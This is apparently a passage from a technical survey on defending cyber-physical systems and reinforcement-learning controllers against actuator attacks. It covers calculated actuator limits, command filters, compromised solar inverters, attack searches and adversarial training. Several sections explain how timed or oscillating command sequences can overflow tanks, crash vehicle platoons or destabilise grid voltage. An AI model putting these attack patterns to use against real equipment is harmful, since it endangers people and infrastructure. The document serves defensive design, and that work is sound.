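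The "loosest" limits here are those with the smallest sum of 1/γᵢ. That sum grows quickly when any limit gets close to zero, so the method avoids disabling an actuator. It counts all actuators equally, so a designer who needs one more than another would have to add weights.

Their numerical example has two states and two actuators, and danger begins when 0.1x₁ + x₂ reaches 3. For a danger defined by a single inequality like this one, a designer can also calculate the exact worst case, without an ellipsoid. If ūᵢ is the limit on actuator i and Bᵢ is the i-th column of B, an attacker who starts from x = 0 can push c·x up to

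Σⱼ Σᵢ |cᵀAʲBᵢ| ūᵢ, summed over all actuators i and all delays j = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is the most that one command can add to c·x after j further steps. The sum extends the box's worst case for a single time step, b‖c‖₁, over time. In a stable system the terms shrink quickly, so a few dozen are enough. For the example, the sum gives the last column of this table.

| Limits | Actuator 1 | Actuator 2 | Worst case of 0.1x₁ + x₂ |
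|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | 2.83 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Kafash and colleagues, separate limits | 2.75 | 2.27 | 2.63 |
| Kafash and colleagues, equal limits | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.60 |
| Physical limits, both cut by 7.6% | 2.61 | 2.92 | Just under 3 |

An attack can succeed under the physical limits, but not under either set of limits from the ellipsoid method. Both sets are stricter than safety requires, stopping the attacker about 12% short of the danger line. With separate limits, the method cuts the second actuator's range by 28%, when cutting both ranges by 7.6% would have been enough. Kafash and colleagues simulated 10,000 random trajectories of 1,000 steps each under the equal limits and found that the ellipsoid fitted them closely. The exact sum is a stricter check than random trajectories, and it shows that there was still some slack. Ellipsoids remain useful when the safe region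 has curved boundaries or when the designer wants to choose a controller or filter at the same time as the bounds.

The worst attack in this example changes direction over time. It can push 0.1x₁ + x₂ to 3.25, whereas holding both actuators at fixed extremes never gets it above about 1.4, even with the physical limits. Giraldo and colleagues similarly found that a successful attack on a line of automated vehicles had to create an oscillation. Someone who tested only constant extreme commands could easily conclude that such a system was safe.

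### What the guarantee requires

The calculation uses A, B and the limits but not the policy. It is therefore no harder for a neural network with millions of weights than for a simple rule, and the guarantee still holds if the network is retrained or an attacker replaces it. However, the calculation allows for every possible sequence of actions, including many that a working controller would never produce. If the attacker can reach only some of the actuators, the limits may be tighter than necessary.

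The model has to be accurate, which may be the hardest condition to meet for a learned controller, since engineers often turn to reinforcement learning when they lack a good model. Real equipment is rarely exactly linear, and Kafash and colleagues' equations also leave out disturbances such as wind or a change in load, which can reduce the safety margin. According to Anand and colleagues, the computing time for matrix searches of this kind grows at least with the cube of the number of states, so they scale poorly to systems such as the Swedish power grid, which has about 3,100 states.

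The proof also requires the equipment to start somewhere inside the ellipsoid. A state can be outside it without yet being dangerous. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed, but no permitted braking command will stop it in time.

Finally, the equipment has to be stable on its own. Change the 0.9 in the room example to 1.1:

x[k+1] = 1.1x[k] + u[k]

Now any deviation grows by 10% at each step unless the controller corrects it. An attacker needs only to give a small push and then do nothing, so the reachable set is unbounded however small ū is. Tighter limits also make recovery harder, because once x is above 10ū, the growth at each step exceeds the strongest permitted correction and the controller can't bring the state back. In the borderline case x[k+1] = x[k] + u[k], which describes a tank with an inlet and no outlet, a smaller valve delays the overflow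 but does not prevent it.

Many of the machines that people most want to protect are unstable in this sense, including most multirotor drones, which tip over without constant correction. Anand and colleagues describe a workaround in which a secondary controller that attackers cannot reach stabilises the equipment locally, while a primary controller sends commands over the network. The matrix A then describes the equipment together with its local controller, and the limit applies to the network commands. The local controller needs some actuator range of its own, because it can't stabilise the equipment if the network commands use the whole range.

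In *Secondary safety control for systems with sector bounded nonlinearities*, Lin, Chong and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to systems with a nonlinear part whose graph stays between two straight lines. In *Sampling-based Computation of Viability Domain to Prevent Safety Violations by Attackers*, Garg, Cardenas and Sanfelice consider a wider class of nonlinear systems. They divide the inputs into secure ones and vulnerable ones, which an attacker may set anywhere in a permitted range. At each point on the boundary of the safe region, they check that some secure input can keep the state from leaving, whatever values the attacker gives the vulnerable inputs and despite a bounded disturbance.

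A computer cannot check every point on a boundary, so Garg and colleagues check a finite sample and require an extra margin to account for the points in between. If the check fails, their algorithm narrows the range of the vulnerable inputs, then tries more sample points, and then shrinks the region of permitted starting states. They say the amount of computation depends only on the number of sample points, which they consider an advantage over methods whose computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But covering a boundary at a fixed spacing also takes exponentially more points as state variables are added, so the advantage may be small for large systems.

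*Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* (2025) treats choosing actuators and setting their limits as a single problem, which is computationally hard because the effect of each limit depends on which other actuators are in use. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* takes on a narrower task, protecting a widely used industrial testbed from an attacker who controls one actuator. Such an attacker could make the original design unsafe, but the paper modifies the design and proves that it stays safe under any attack on a single actuator.

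### Filtering commands instead of clipping them

Anand and colleagues' review of networked control security groups actuator limits with input filters as one way to reduce the damage from an attack. Other ways include redesigning the controller, adjusting alarm thresholds and adding sensors. The review covers limits chosen to reduce the volume of the reachable set and limits chosen to keep that set away from dangerous states. Only the second kind guarantees safety, because a small set can still contain a dangerous state. According to the review, conservative limits can also harm normal performance.

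One reason for that harm is that a fixed limit treats a brief command in the same way as a sustained one. In the room example, a sustained push moves the state almost to 10ū, but a command that alternates between ū and −ū never moves it beyond ū. Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, therefore propose a filter that takes account of past commands:

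dz/dt = A_f z + B_f u

u_f = C_f z + D_f u

Here u is the command the filter receives, u_f is the command it sends to the actuator, and z is the filter's memory. The designer chooses the four matrices so that an ellipsoid containing the reachable set lies inside the safe region. A second condition limits how much the filter may alter commands, measured by the H∞ norm, which is the largest ratio, over all frequencies, of the size of the filter's change to the size of the original command.

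In principle, such a filter can weaken slow, sustained commands and let quick ones through. But it does not replace clipping, because the proof assumes that the incoming commands already lie within a known bound, which something else has to enforce. A linear filter also can't treat large commands differently from small ones. If it halves a sustained attack, it also halves a small, sustained correction, which clipping would leave unchanged.

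The worked example is not strong evidence for the filter. Each of its two actuators follows dx/dt = −150x + 100u, and the commands have a maximum magnitude of 2. An actuator that receives the largest command indefinitely settles at 200/150, or about 1.33, well below the safe limit of about 8. No permitted attack could therefore have damaged either actuator, even without a filter. Escudero and colleagues inferred that attacks were feasible from an ellipsoid that extended beyond the safe region, but an ellipsoid can extend beyond that region even when the reachable set inside it does not.

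The calculated matrices also produce a simple filter. It passes about 46% of all commands at every frequency, so it does little more than roughly halve them.

Giraldo and colleagues' method includes a search for a sequence of permitted actions that ends in a dangerous state, which could have settled whether the unfiltered system was at risk. Finding such a sequence proves that the system is insecure. If the ellipsoid contains no dangerous states, the system is secure. If the ellipsoid does contain some but the search finds no sequence that reaches them, the method can't determine whether the system is secure.

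Later work applies filters to more complicated systems. *Safety-Preserving Filters Against Stealthy Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2023) includes the controller, an attack detector and false sensor readings in its model. To do this, it assumes a known bound on the signals the attacker adds. The defender cannot enforce this attack budget, so the guarantee is weaker in this respect than one based on a limit at the actuator. *Safety Filters Against Actuator Attacks* (Escudero, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) simulates a filter for an airplane's stability augmentation system, which helps keep the aircraft steady in flight.

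### Compromised inverters on a power network

The same kind of reasoning applies to voltage control. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that can also supply or absorb reactive power. Ju and Lin (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks to Distributed Voltage Control in Power Distribution Networks with DERs*, study inverters that each measure their own voltage V and adjust their reactive power q by a fixed rule:

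q[t+1] = clip(q[t] − d(V[t] − 1))

The step size d sets how strongly the inverter reacts, and the clip keeps q within a permitted range. An attacker who takes over some of the inverters can set their reactive power to any value in that range, but not outside it. Ju and Lin suggest that specialised circuits in each device, which would be harder to compromise than its software, could enforce the range.

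Ju and Lin show that a capable attacker can roughly double the damage by exploiting the voltage corrections that the uncompromised inverters keep making. Let X_cj be the change in voltage at point c for each unit of reactive power from inverter j. If the attacker moves inverter j from the middle of its range to one end, the voltage at c immediately changes by |X_cj| times half the width of the range. The worst change over time is about |X_cj| times the full width. An attacker can cause this without knowing the layout of the network, and the effects of several compromised inverters add up.

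Ju and Lin also derive the exact worst case, which is a sum of absolute values over time like the one for Kafash and colleagues' example. In Ju and Lin's simulations, the worst case was slightly more than double the immediate effect, as long as the step size was moderate. The sum is finite only if the inverters do not overcorrect, which requires the largest eigenvalue of DX to be below 2, where D is the diagonal matrix of step sizes. If the whole network meets this condition, it stays stable whichever inverters the attacker takes over. On a simulated 16-bus feeder, the condition allowed step sizes up to about 40, and Ju and Lin used 15.

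The derivation assumes that the uncompromised inverters have unlimited reactive power. When Ju and Lin gave every inverter a limited range and simulated random cases, the damage was still about double the immediate effect in at least 98% of them and smaller in the rest.

They then used optimisation to look for the ranges that gave an attacker the least influence. The ranges still had to be wide enough to keep the voltage within 10% of its nominal value when there was no attack, for any solar output within a given band. Inverters near the substation received wider ranges because they have less effect on the points that Ju and Lin wanted to protect.

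A simulated 34-node feeder, based on a real one in Arizona, was used to calculate how much solar output could vary while total voltage deviation stayed within 20%. With one compromised inverter, the output at each bus could vary by about 600 kW either side of its midpoint. This fell to 400 kW with two and 300 kW with three. A deviation of 20% is four times what the normal service range in ANSI C84.1 allows, so a utility that had to stay within that range during an attack could accept much less variation.

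This analysis assumes that the uncompromised inverters follow a known, simple rule, so replacing that rule with a neural network would require a new analysis. To get a guarantee for learned controllers, a designer could instead assume that every inverter might do anything within its range. In Ju and Lin's linear network model, the voltage at point c would then stay within a band whose width is the sum, over all inverters j, of |X_cj| times the width of inverter j's range, plus the variation from load and solar output. This guarantee would hold for any policy and any number of compromised inverters, but the ranges would have to be much narrower than if only one or two inverters could be compromised.

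## Choosing the limits by repeated testing

Designers can use control theory to calculate safe limits, but only if they have a good model of the equipment. A designer who has just a simulator can search by trial and error instead, by setting limits, attacking the system, and tightening the limits if the attack succeeds. The chosen limits may not stop attacks that the designer didn't test. In one published simulation of a line of vehicles, a limit that stopped the obvious attack still allowed a cleverer one to cause a crash.

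### The search, step by step

To search for suitable limits, the designer needs a simulator, a definition of danger, a minimum standard for performance when there is no attack, and a way of finding attacks.

1. Start with the actuators' physical limits.
2. Look for the most damaging sequence of commands that the current limits permit.
3. If it reaches a dangerous state, tighten the limits and go back to step 2.
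4. If it does not, measure clean performance. If performance is too low, loosen the limits a little and go back to step 2.
5. Stop at the loosest limits that no attack has beaten. If performance is still too low, limits alone cannot protect this system.
6. Repeat the attack search and the performance measurement under conditions that played no part in the earlier steps.

If all actuators share one limit, the designer can test the midpoint between the tightest limit known to fail and the loosest known to pass, and then repeat. Narrowing a range of 0 to 4 to a width of less than 0.1 takes six attack searches, one for each midpoint.

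This shortcut assumes that tightening a limit never helps the attacker. That is true if the attacker sets every limited command, because any sequence of commands that fits within tight limits also fits within looser ones. But if the limits also restrict the controller's own corrections, a controller that needs a large command to recover may do worse under tighter limits, and the designer then has to test the whole range of limits.

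### Why the attack has to be designed again

Step 2 is the slowest, but replaying one attack against each new set of limits can miss other attacks that would succeed. Experiments in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed this problem with a different defence, retraining the policy. An adversary learned to beat a trained agent in a simulated game called You Shall Not Pass. Retraining the agent against that adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New adversaries trained against the retrained agent then won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining.

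*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for programs that play the board game Go, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on one known attack.

Retraining a policy can introduce new weaknesses, whereas tightening a limit only removes options from an attacker who controls the commands. But repeating an old attack is a weak test of a new limit. Clipping the attack's commands can spoil their timing or leave the system just short of a dangerous state, even when a different sequence within the limit would reach it.

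A new search can also miss attacks. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tested a defence against attacks designed without it in mind, and then against attacks redesigned to get past it. The redesigned attacks reduced the agent's reward by up to 28% more, but some of them did less damage than the originals. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original attack, so in those cases the search had missed a stronger attack that was already known. A designer should therefore include the old attacks, clipped to the new limits, in every new search.

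Without a usable model, the designer can train a second reinforcement learning agent as the attacker. The agent in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022) attacked a rule-based voltage controller on a simulated network. It learned to switch its own settings rapidly back and forth, so that the controller's corrections added to the voltage problems. It discovered this without being told it would work, although its reward discouraged the behaviour in the short run. Training an attacker becomes harder as the number of actuators grows. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) notes that one training method can struggle when the attacker has many quantities to set.

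### Four water tanks

Giraldo and colleagues tested calculated limits in two simulations. In the first, two pumps feed four tanks, each 20 cm high. Each pump sends part of its water to a lower tank and the rest to an upper tank, which drains into the other lower tank. The controller keeps the lower tanks at 12 cm. The pumps accept 0 to 12 volts and normally run at 8.6 and 3.2 volts. The system is in danger if any tank overflows.

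Giraldo and colleagues tried four attacks on the original pumps. Adding a constant to the pump commands made one tank overflow. A command sequence optimised for the attack filled both lower tanks to the brim. Random commands and a growing distortion of the sensor readings had little effect, so a designer who tried only those two would have concluded that the original pumps were safe.

The calculated limits allow the pumps to move 1.48 and 1.65 volts either side of their normal settings, giving ranges of 7.12 to 10.08 volts and 1.55 to 4.85 volts, each about a quarter of the original. Under these limits, none of the attacks made a tank overflow. Giraldo and colleagues also reran the optimisation with the new limits, for attacks of 200, 500 and 5,000 steps, and found no solution. But they searched only for sequences that filled both lower tanks to the brim at once, although one overflowing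 tank is enough to do harm. The evidence that no attack can succeed is therefore the ellipsoid they calculated around the reachable set, rather than the failed search.

For these tanks there is also a simpler check. Pumping in more water never lowers the level in any tank, so the strongest attack is to run both pumps at their upper limits until the levels stop rising. According to the linear model, the fullest tank then settles at

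12 + 1.83 × 1.48 + 2.57 × 1.65 ≈ 18.95 cm

Each extra volt at the first pump eventually adds 1.83 centimetres, and each extra volt at the second eventually adds 2.57 centimetres. These factors follow from the published tank and pump measurements.

Making both limits 15% wider would cause the tank to overflow, although the linear model suggests there is room for this because it leaves about a centimetre below the rim. Water leaves a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, but the linear model replaces that curve with a straight line. When the square root is used instead, the tank settles at about 19.9 cm under the existing limits, less than a millimetre below the rim. The ellipsoid method was stricter than the linear model required, which happened to make up for the model's error.

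The pumps do not need lower limits, because slowing a pump cannot make a tank overflow. Ranges of 0 to 10.08 volts and 0 to 4.85 volts would be just as safe against overflow and would give the controller a wider choice of voltages. The published method does not find these ranges because it sets each limit equally far in both directions. A designer working by trial and error could loosen the lower limits separately and see that no attack succeeded.

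### Four vehicles in a line

The second simulation has four automated vehicles travelling 2 metres apart at 30 metres per second. Each vehicle has a controller that uses the vehicle's own sensors to keep its distance, and also receives acceleration commands over a wireless network. The attacker controls the commands to the first and last vehicles and tries to make the middle two collide. The distance controllers keep working, so the spacing is stable when there are no network commands.

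| Limit on network commands | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes and rear vehicle accelerates, both at full strength | Crash in 2 seconds |
| 2.3 m/s² | The same, for longer | No crash |
| 2.3 m/s² | Sequence optimised for this limit | Crash within 80 steps of 0.1 seconds |
| 1.58 m/s² | The sequence optimised for 2.3 m/s², clipped to 1.58 | No crash |

The optimised attack makes the rear vehicle accelerate, brake and accelerate again. The distance controllers act rather like springs between the vehicles, and pushes timed to the springs' natural rhythm compress them further than a steady push does.

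A limit that withstands one fixed attack may still be unsafe. According to the published equations, the steady attack no longer causes a crash once the limit is lowered to a little over 3 m/s². A designer who replayed only that attack would have accepted a limit of 3 m/s², even though a better attack causes a crash at 2.3 m/s².

The last run in the table has the same weakness, because Giraldo and colleagues did not search for a new attack at 1.58 m/s². They again relied on the ellipsoid, which at this limit no longer contains any state in which two vehicles touch. Their results do not show where the true threshold lies between 1.58 and 2.3 m/s².

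Applying the exact worst-case sum from control theory to the published equations gives a threshold of about 2.2 or 2.5 m/s², depending on how the continuous motion is converted into steps of 0.1 seconds. The reported crash at 2.3 m/s² is possible only if the lower figure is right, in which case the calculated limit is nearly 30% stricter than necessary.

In a linear model like this one, changing a shared limit changes only the size of the most damaging pattern of commands. A designer who had found the strongest attack at 4 m/s² could have scaled it down for every later test. The search in *DARIA* accepted any sequence that caused a crash, whether or not it was the strongest. Scaling also stops working when a learned policy still controls some of the actuators, because the policy's reactions can change with the limits, so the designer has to search again each time.

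### Trial and error compared with calculation

Repeated testing can handle limits of any shape and can use a detailed simulator that includes the learned policy and the square roots that a linear model leaves out. However, it does not show whether the limits stop attacks that the search did not find. Calculating the limits covers every permitted attack, but it requires a linear model and a set of inequalities that describe danger.

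The two methods also scale differently. If each of m actuators has its own limit and the designer wants to try ten values for each, there are 10ᵐ combinations, so the six devices in Kumar and Ravikumar's voltage experiment would need a million attack searches. Multiplying all the physical limits by one common factor reduces this to a handful of searches, but it restricts even actuators that could do little harm.

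For the calculation, Giraldo and colleagues count the unknowns as

n(n + 1)/2 + m

where n is the number of states. The four tanks and two pumps give 12 unknowns. Each extra actuator adds only one, but the count grows with the square of the number of states. Giraldo and colleagues say that the method can easily handle large systems, because the calculation is needed only once, at the design stage. Anand and colleagues are more pessimistic, and the numbers support them, since the Swedish power grid's 3,100 states would mean 4.8 million unknowns.

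A shared limit also simplifies the calculation. Kafash and colleagues show that the ellipsoid keeps its shape and grows in proportion to the limit, so the designer can calculate it once for a limit of 1 and then scale it until it touches the nearest dangerous state.

The methods work well together if the model is accurate. A calculated limit is safe but may be too strict, and a limit that an attack has beaten is too loose, so the best limit lies between them. For the four vehicles, that is between 1.58 and 2.3 m/s². A designer could start at the calculated limit and loosen it gradually, running a new attack search each time.

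### Choosing the actuators as well as their limits

Calculated limits can be very tight. Kafash and colleagues simulated three vehicles 1 metre apart, and the calculation reduced the limits on their network commands from about 1 m/s² to about 0.17, 0.22 and 0.17 m/s². An alternative is to let fewer vehicles accept network commands, so that each one that does can have a looser limit.

*Enhancing Vehicle Platooning Safety via Control Node Placement and Sizing* tries this with lines of 3 and 20 vehicles, 2 metres apart. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 vehicles out of 20, and each choice needs its own limits. To avoid checking them all, the paper first picks the vehicles one at a time, always adding the one that most increases the system's controllability, which measures how easily the chosen commands can steer the whole line. Picking 8 vehicles this way takes 132 comparisons. The paper then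 uses Kafash and colleagues' method to calculate limits for the chosen vehicles. The others get a limit of zero, so they ignore the network and rely on their own sensors.

| Vehicles in line | Vehicles accepting commands | Average limit | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 m/s² | 1.15 m/s² |
| 3 | 3 | 0.38 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² |
| 20 | 8 | 0.14 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² |
| 20 | 9 | 0.12 m/s² | 1.11 m/s² |
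| 20 | 12 | 0.09 m/s² | 1.14 m/s² |

In these examples, the sum of the acceleration limits hardly changes as more vehicles accept commands, so each additional vehicle lowers the limits for the others. With 12 vehicles accepting commands, each can change its speed by only about 0.08 to 0.10 metres per second every second, which is very little for cooperative driving.

It is unclear whether the paper picks the right vehicles, because it chooses them before considering which states are dangerous, and the commands that steer the line most easily are also useful to attackers. The one-at-a-time method is supposed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible result, but that figure measures controllability rather than safety or driving performance. The paper checks its limits with random trajectories, which are unlikely to include the strongest attack. The guarantee also depends on the other vehicles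 ignoring the network, so it no longer holds if an attacker can make one of them accept commands again.

### Limits that fit only the test data

A designer who keeps adjusting limits until a simulation goes well may choose limits that work poorly in other conditions. The range of 10 to 20 that Kumar and Ravikumar chose carries this risk, because they report results for only one day. Statistics can be used to estimate roughly how many days of results such a search needs.

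The scenario approach is a design method that replaces all possible conditions with a random sample and requires the design to work in every sampled case. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives a sufficient sample size:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n)

Here n is the number of quantities the designer adjusts, ε is the acceptable probability of failure under new conditions, and β is the risk that the sample was misleading. If a designer adjusts one lower and one upper limit, accepts failure on 1% of days and wants 99.9% confidence, the formula requires 1,782 days of data. With separate lower and upper limits for six devices, n is 12 and the requirement rises to 3,782 days. With those twelve limits, Gao and Yu's 576 days of load data would be enough for a failure rate of about 6.6%. With only one day of data, the formula gives no useful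 guarantee.

*On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) explains that the result holds for any probability distribution of the conditions, but that a design's actual failure rate still depends on which cases were sampled. The theory also assumes independent samples and a convex design problem, which roughly means that any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Days in the same week are not independent, because they have similar weather and demand, and a learned controller in a realistic simulator may not give a convex problem. For these reasons, the numbers can guide the choice of limits but are not guaranteed to hold.

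Limits that fail on 1% of days fail on three or four days a year, and an attacker who is already inside the system can wait for one of them. A low average failure rate is therefore much less reassuring about sabotage than about accidents. The designer should search for the strongest attack on each sampled day and deliberately add rare, difficult conditions to the sample.

A separate final test needs fewer cases, since the designer no longer adjusts anything. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Passing them all is therefore reasonable evidence of a lower rate, as long as the attack search in each test is good. But if the limits fail and the designer adjusts them, the next test needs new cases, because the old ones have become part of the design data.

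An operator can also create new conditions, for example by raising the target level in the lower water tanks from 12 to 13 cm. If the software keeps the limits at 1.48 and 1.65 volts either side of the pumps' normal settings, the permitted ranges move up with those settings. Running both pumps at their highest permitted voltages would then raise the water in the fullest tank to about 21 cm, and the tank would overflow. If the upper limits instead stay at 10.08 and 4.85 volts, the level still cannot pass 19.9 cm.

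## Experiments that tamper with the actions of trained agents

Clipping does not change a false command that is already inside the permitted range. Experiments on simulated robots and vehicles show that such commands can do a lot of damage, even when each one differs only slightly from what the policy issued. Researchers have trained agents to withstand tampering and added software that repairs commands before they reach the motors. Both can help, but none of these experiments compares them with a clip tighter than the equipment's own range.

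### Attack budgets per step and over time

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) measured this damage in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent must land a small spacecraft on a pad. The agent issues two commands between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. The attacker can read the agent's network and run a copy of the simulation. At each step, the attacker adds a change δ to the commands.

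The simpler of the two attacks limits the size of the change to each action to a budget b. The attacker picks a harmful change for the current step without considering later steps. The other attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps. The attacker simulates the window, works out a harmful change for each step, and gives most of the budget to the steps with the largest changes. The attacker then applies only the first change and plans again with the remaining budget.

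To compare the attacks fairly, Lee and colleagues set b = B/H. With B = 3 and H = 5, an average change of 0.6 per step, only the planned attack noticeably reduced the agent's reward. With B = 5, the step-by-step attack also did damage, and the planned attack did severe damage. Spreading the same budgets over 10 steps generally weakened the attacks. At very large budgets, planning helped less because the step-by-step attack already did nearly as much harm as possible.

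Planning helps the attacker because it can keep its budget for the moment when a change does the most harm. The largest possible change to both commands, from one corner of the permitted square to the opposite corner, has a Euclidean length of 2√2, or about 2.83, so a budget of 3 is enough to control the spacecraft completely for one step in every five. A test that used only a small constant bias would miss this kind of attack.

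The strength of an attack with a given budget also depends on the norm. Lee and colleagues used both the L1 norm and the L2 norm. With a budget of 1, an L1 attacker can change one command by 1 or both by 0.5, while an L2 attacker can change both by about 0.71. The L2 attacker can do everything the L1 attacker can and more, but in practice the difference may be small. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, ran the step-by-step attack on Lunar Lander with a budget of 1. It cut the average score from 2.21 to 0.74 with the L1 norm and to 0.60 with the L2 norm. On their scale, a score below 1 means that the spacecraft crashed or flew out of view.

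The direction and timing of the changes can matter more than their size. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* tests attacks on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot with six commands between −1 and 1. Attackers could change each command by up to 0.2. Adding or subtracting 0.2 at random reduced an ordinary agent's return (its total reward over an episode) from 3,953 to 3,581, a loss of 9%. Changes chosen to minimise the long-term return reduced it to 740, a loss of 81%. Clipping commands to between −1 and 1 would not affect any tampered command that started between −0.8 and 0.8.

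Designers can also use attacks like these to find which commands need the tightest limits. In Lunar Lander, the planned attack used most of its budget on the main engine in nearly every episode. In one episode, the spacecraft landed, took off again and hovered until time ran out. The simulator makes this easier because it turns the main engine off for any command from −1 to 0 and runs it at 50% to 100% of full power for any command above 0. If the agent turns the engine off with a command of −0.2, adding 0.3 starts it at just over half power, although both commands are well within the allowed range.

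### Agents that use the ends of the range

An agent that turned the engine off with a command of −1 would be safe from any change of up to 1. The same effect may explain a result in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020). In their Car-Goal task, a simulated car with two independently driven wheels has to reach a goal, and a second trained agent tries to divert it elsewhere by adding changes to its commands. Some cars were much harder to divert than others. To find out why, Lee and colleagues added 15 pairs of cars and attackers to their original five, and counted how often each car's commands were exactly −1 or 1. The more often a car used these extremes, the less reward its attacker tended to earn.

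Suppose the attacker can add any number from −1 to 1 to the policy's command, and the simulator clips the result to [−1, 1]. If the policy issues 0, the attacker can produce any command in the range. If the policy issues 1, the attacker can produce only commands from 0 to 1, because the clip removes any push beyond the limit. The attacker can therefore cancel a command of 1 but cannot reverse it.

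This protection also depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker who could add −2 would turn 1 into −1, and real malware need not keep to any budget. The experiment may also exaggerate the protection, because Lee and colleagues' published algorithm adds the attacker's change to an action drawn from a Gaussian distribution. That action can be well outside the allowed range. If nothing clips it first, adding −1 to a command of 2.5 gives 1.5, which is then clipped to 1, the same result as without the attack.

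A tight defensive clip would have a similar effect on an attacker who can add only small biases. Suppose the clip is at ±0.5, the policy issues 0.9 and the attacker adds −0.3. The clip reduces the resulting 0.6 to 0.5, which is what the motor would have received without the attack. The clip does not protect against biases toward zero when the policy's own command is between −0.5 and 0.5.

The Car-Goal finding is a correlation across 20 agents in one task, so something else could explain it. For example, a car that always drives at full power might reach its goal sooner and leave the attacker less time. A low reward can also mean the attacker trained badly. In the same study, attackers that saw only the car's commands diverted it about 5.5 times per episode, compared with 1.5 for attackers that also saw its sensor readings. Extra information cannot weaken the best possible attack, so the better-informed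 attackers must have fallen well short of it.

Many agents learn to use the extremes without any attacker. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses control theory to explain why. If the reward depends only on the state, and the action affects the state's rate of change in proportion to its size, then the value of an action a is c·a plus a constant, where c depends on the state. The best action is 1 if c is positive and −1 if c is negative. If the reward also includes a penalty of a², the best action is c/2, as long as that is between −1 and 1.

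Seyde and colleagues also trained agents that could choose only the lowest or highest value of each command. On standard simulated tasks, these agents generally did about as well as agents with the full range. Attacking these restricted agents would test more directly whether extreme commands make an agent harder to divert.

Lee and colleagues warn that this on-off behaviour increases friction and fatigue in real equipment, which shortens the life of parts. Designers often discourage it through the reward, as with the drone's penalty for abrupt changes and the voltage controller's penalty for moving taps. On-off behaviour could also make other attacks easier, since Lee and colleagues note that earlier research on false observations found smoother policies more robust.

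### Training agents to withstand tampering

Lee and colleagues (2020) also tried adversarial training on agents that had been easy to divert. Training a new agent failed whether the attacker was trained alongside it or beforehand. Only further training of an agent that could already do the task made it more robust.

| Average per episode | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
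|---|---|---|
| Diversions to the attacker's goal | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct goals reached under attack | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Correct goals reached with no attack | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Under attack, the agents reached one goal or the other about 11.8 times per episode both before and after this training, but the attacker's share of those goals fell from 92% to 51%. Without an attack, the agents reached 18% fewer goals after the training than before it.

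The averages combine two different outcomes. Three of the five agents became robust and remained so when Lee and colleagues trained new attackers against them. These three also used extreme commands much more often than before, which is further evidence for the link. The other two remained vulnerable, possibly because the attack was too strong for them to learn anything useful. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that a very strong attack can make the task impossible to learn, while a very weak one adds little robustness.

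Tan and colleagues trained Lunar Lander agents against the step-by-step attack, seven for each norm.

| Attack | Agent | Score with no attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| L1 norm | Adversarially trained | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| L2 norm | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| L2 norm | Adversarially trained | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The L2 agents' normal performance fell by about a fifth, so *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, is right only about the L1 agents when it describes this work as improving resilience without reducing normal performance. Both groups also scored higher under attack than without one. They had trained with tampering at every step, and the attack was predictable from their own policies, so they may have come to depend on the tampering. Tan and colleagues did not report how these agents handled the planned attack, which can do more damage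 with the same budget.

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) trained agents against two models of tampering, replacement and blending. Under replacement, there is a probability α that the equipment receives the attacker's action ā instead of the policy's action a. Under blending, it receives a weighted average of the two, (1 − α)a + αā.

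Neither blending nor random replacement takes a command outside its range, so clipping commands to that range has no effect. If α, the attacker's weight in the blend and the probability of replacement, is 0.1 and the range is −1 to 1, blending moves a command by at most 0.2, whereas random replacement gives the attacker full control a tenth of the time. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also uses random replacement, but sets only an upper limit on its probability.

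In most tasks, agents trained with either version of Tessler and colleagues' method did better than ordinary ones, even without disturbances. The replacement version did worse at balancing a pole, perhaps because the attacker made the task too hard. However, the tests used random actions and changes to the robots' mass, which are much weaker than a planned attack.

The optimal-adversary-aware method in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* avoids training a separate attacker. Instead, it learns to estimate how much reward an agent would collect if every later action suffered the worst permitted change:

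Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[min Q(s′, a′ + δ)], where no command changes by more than ε

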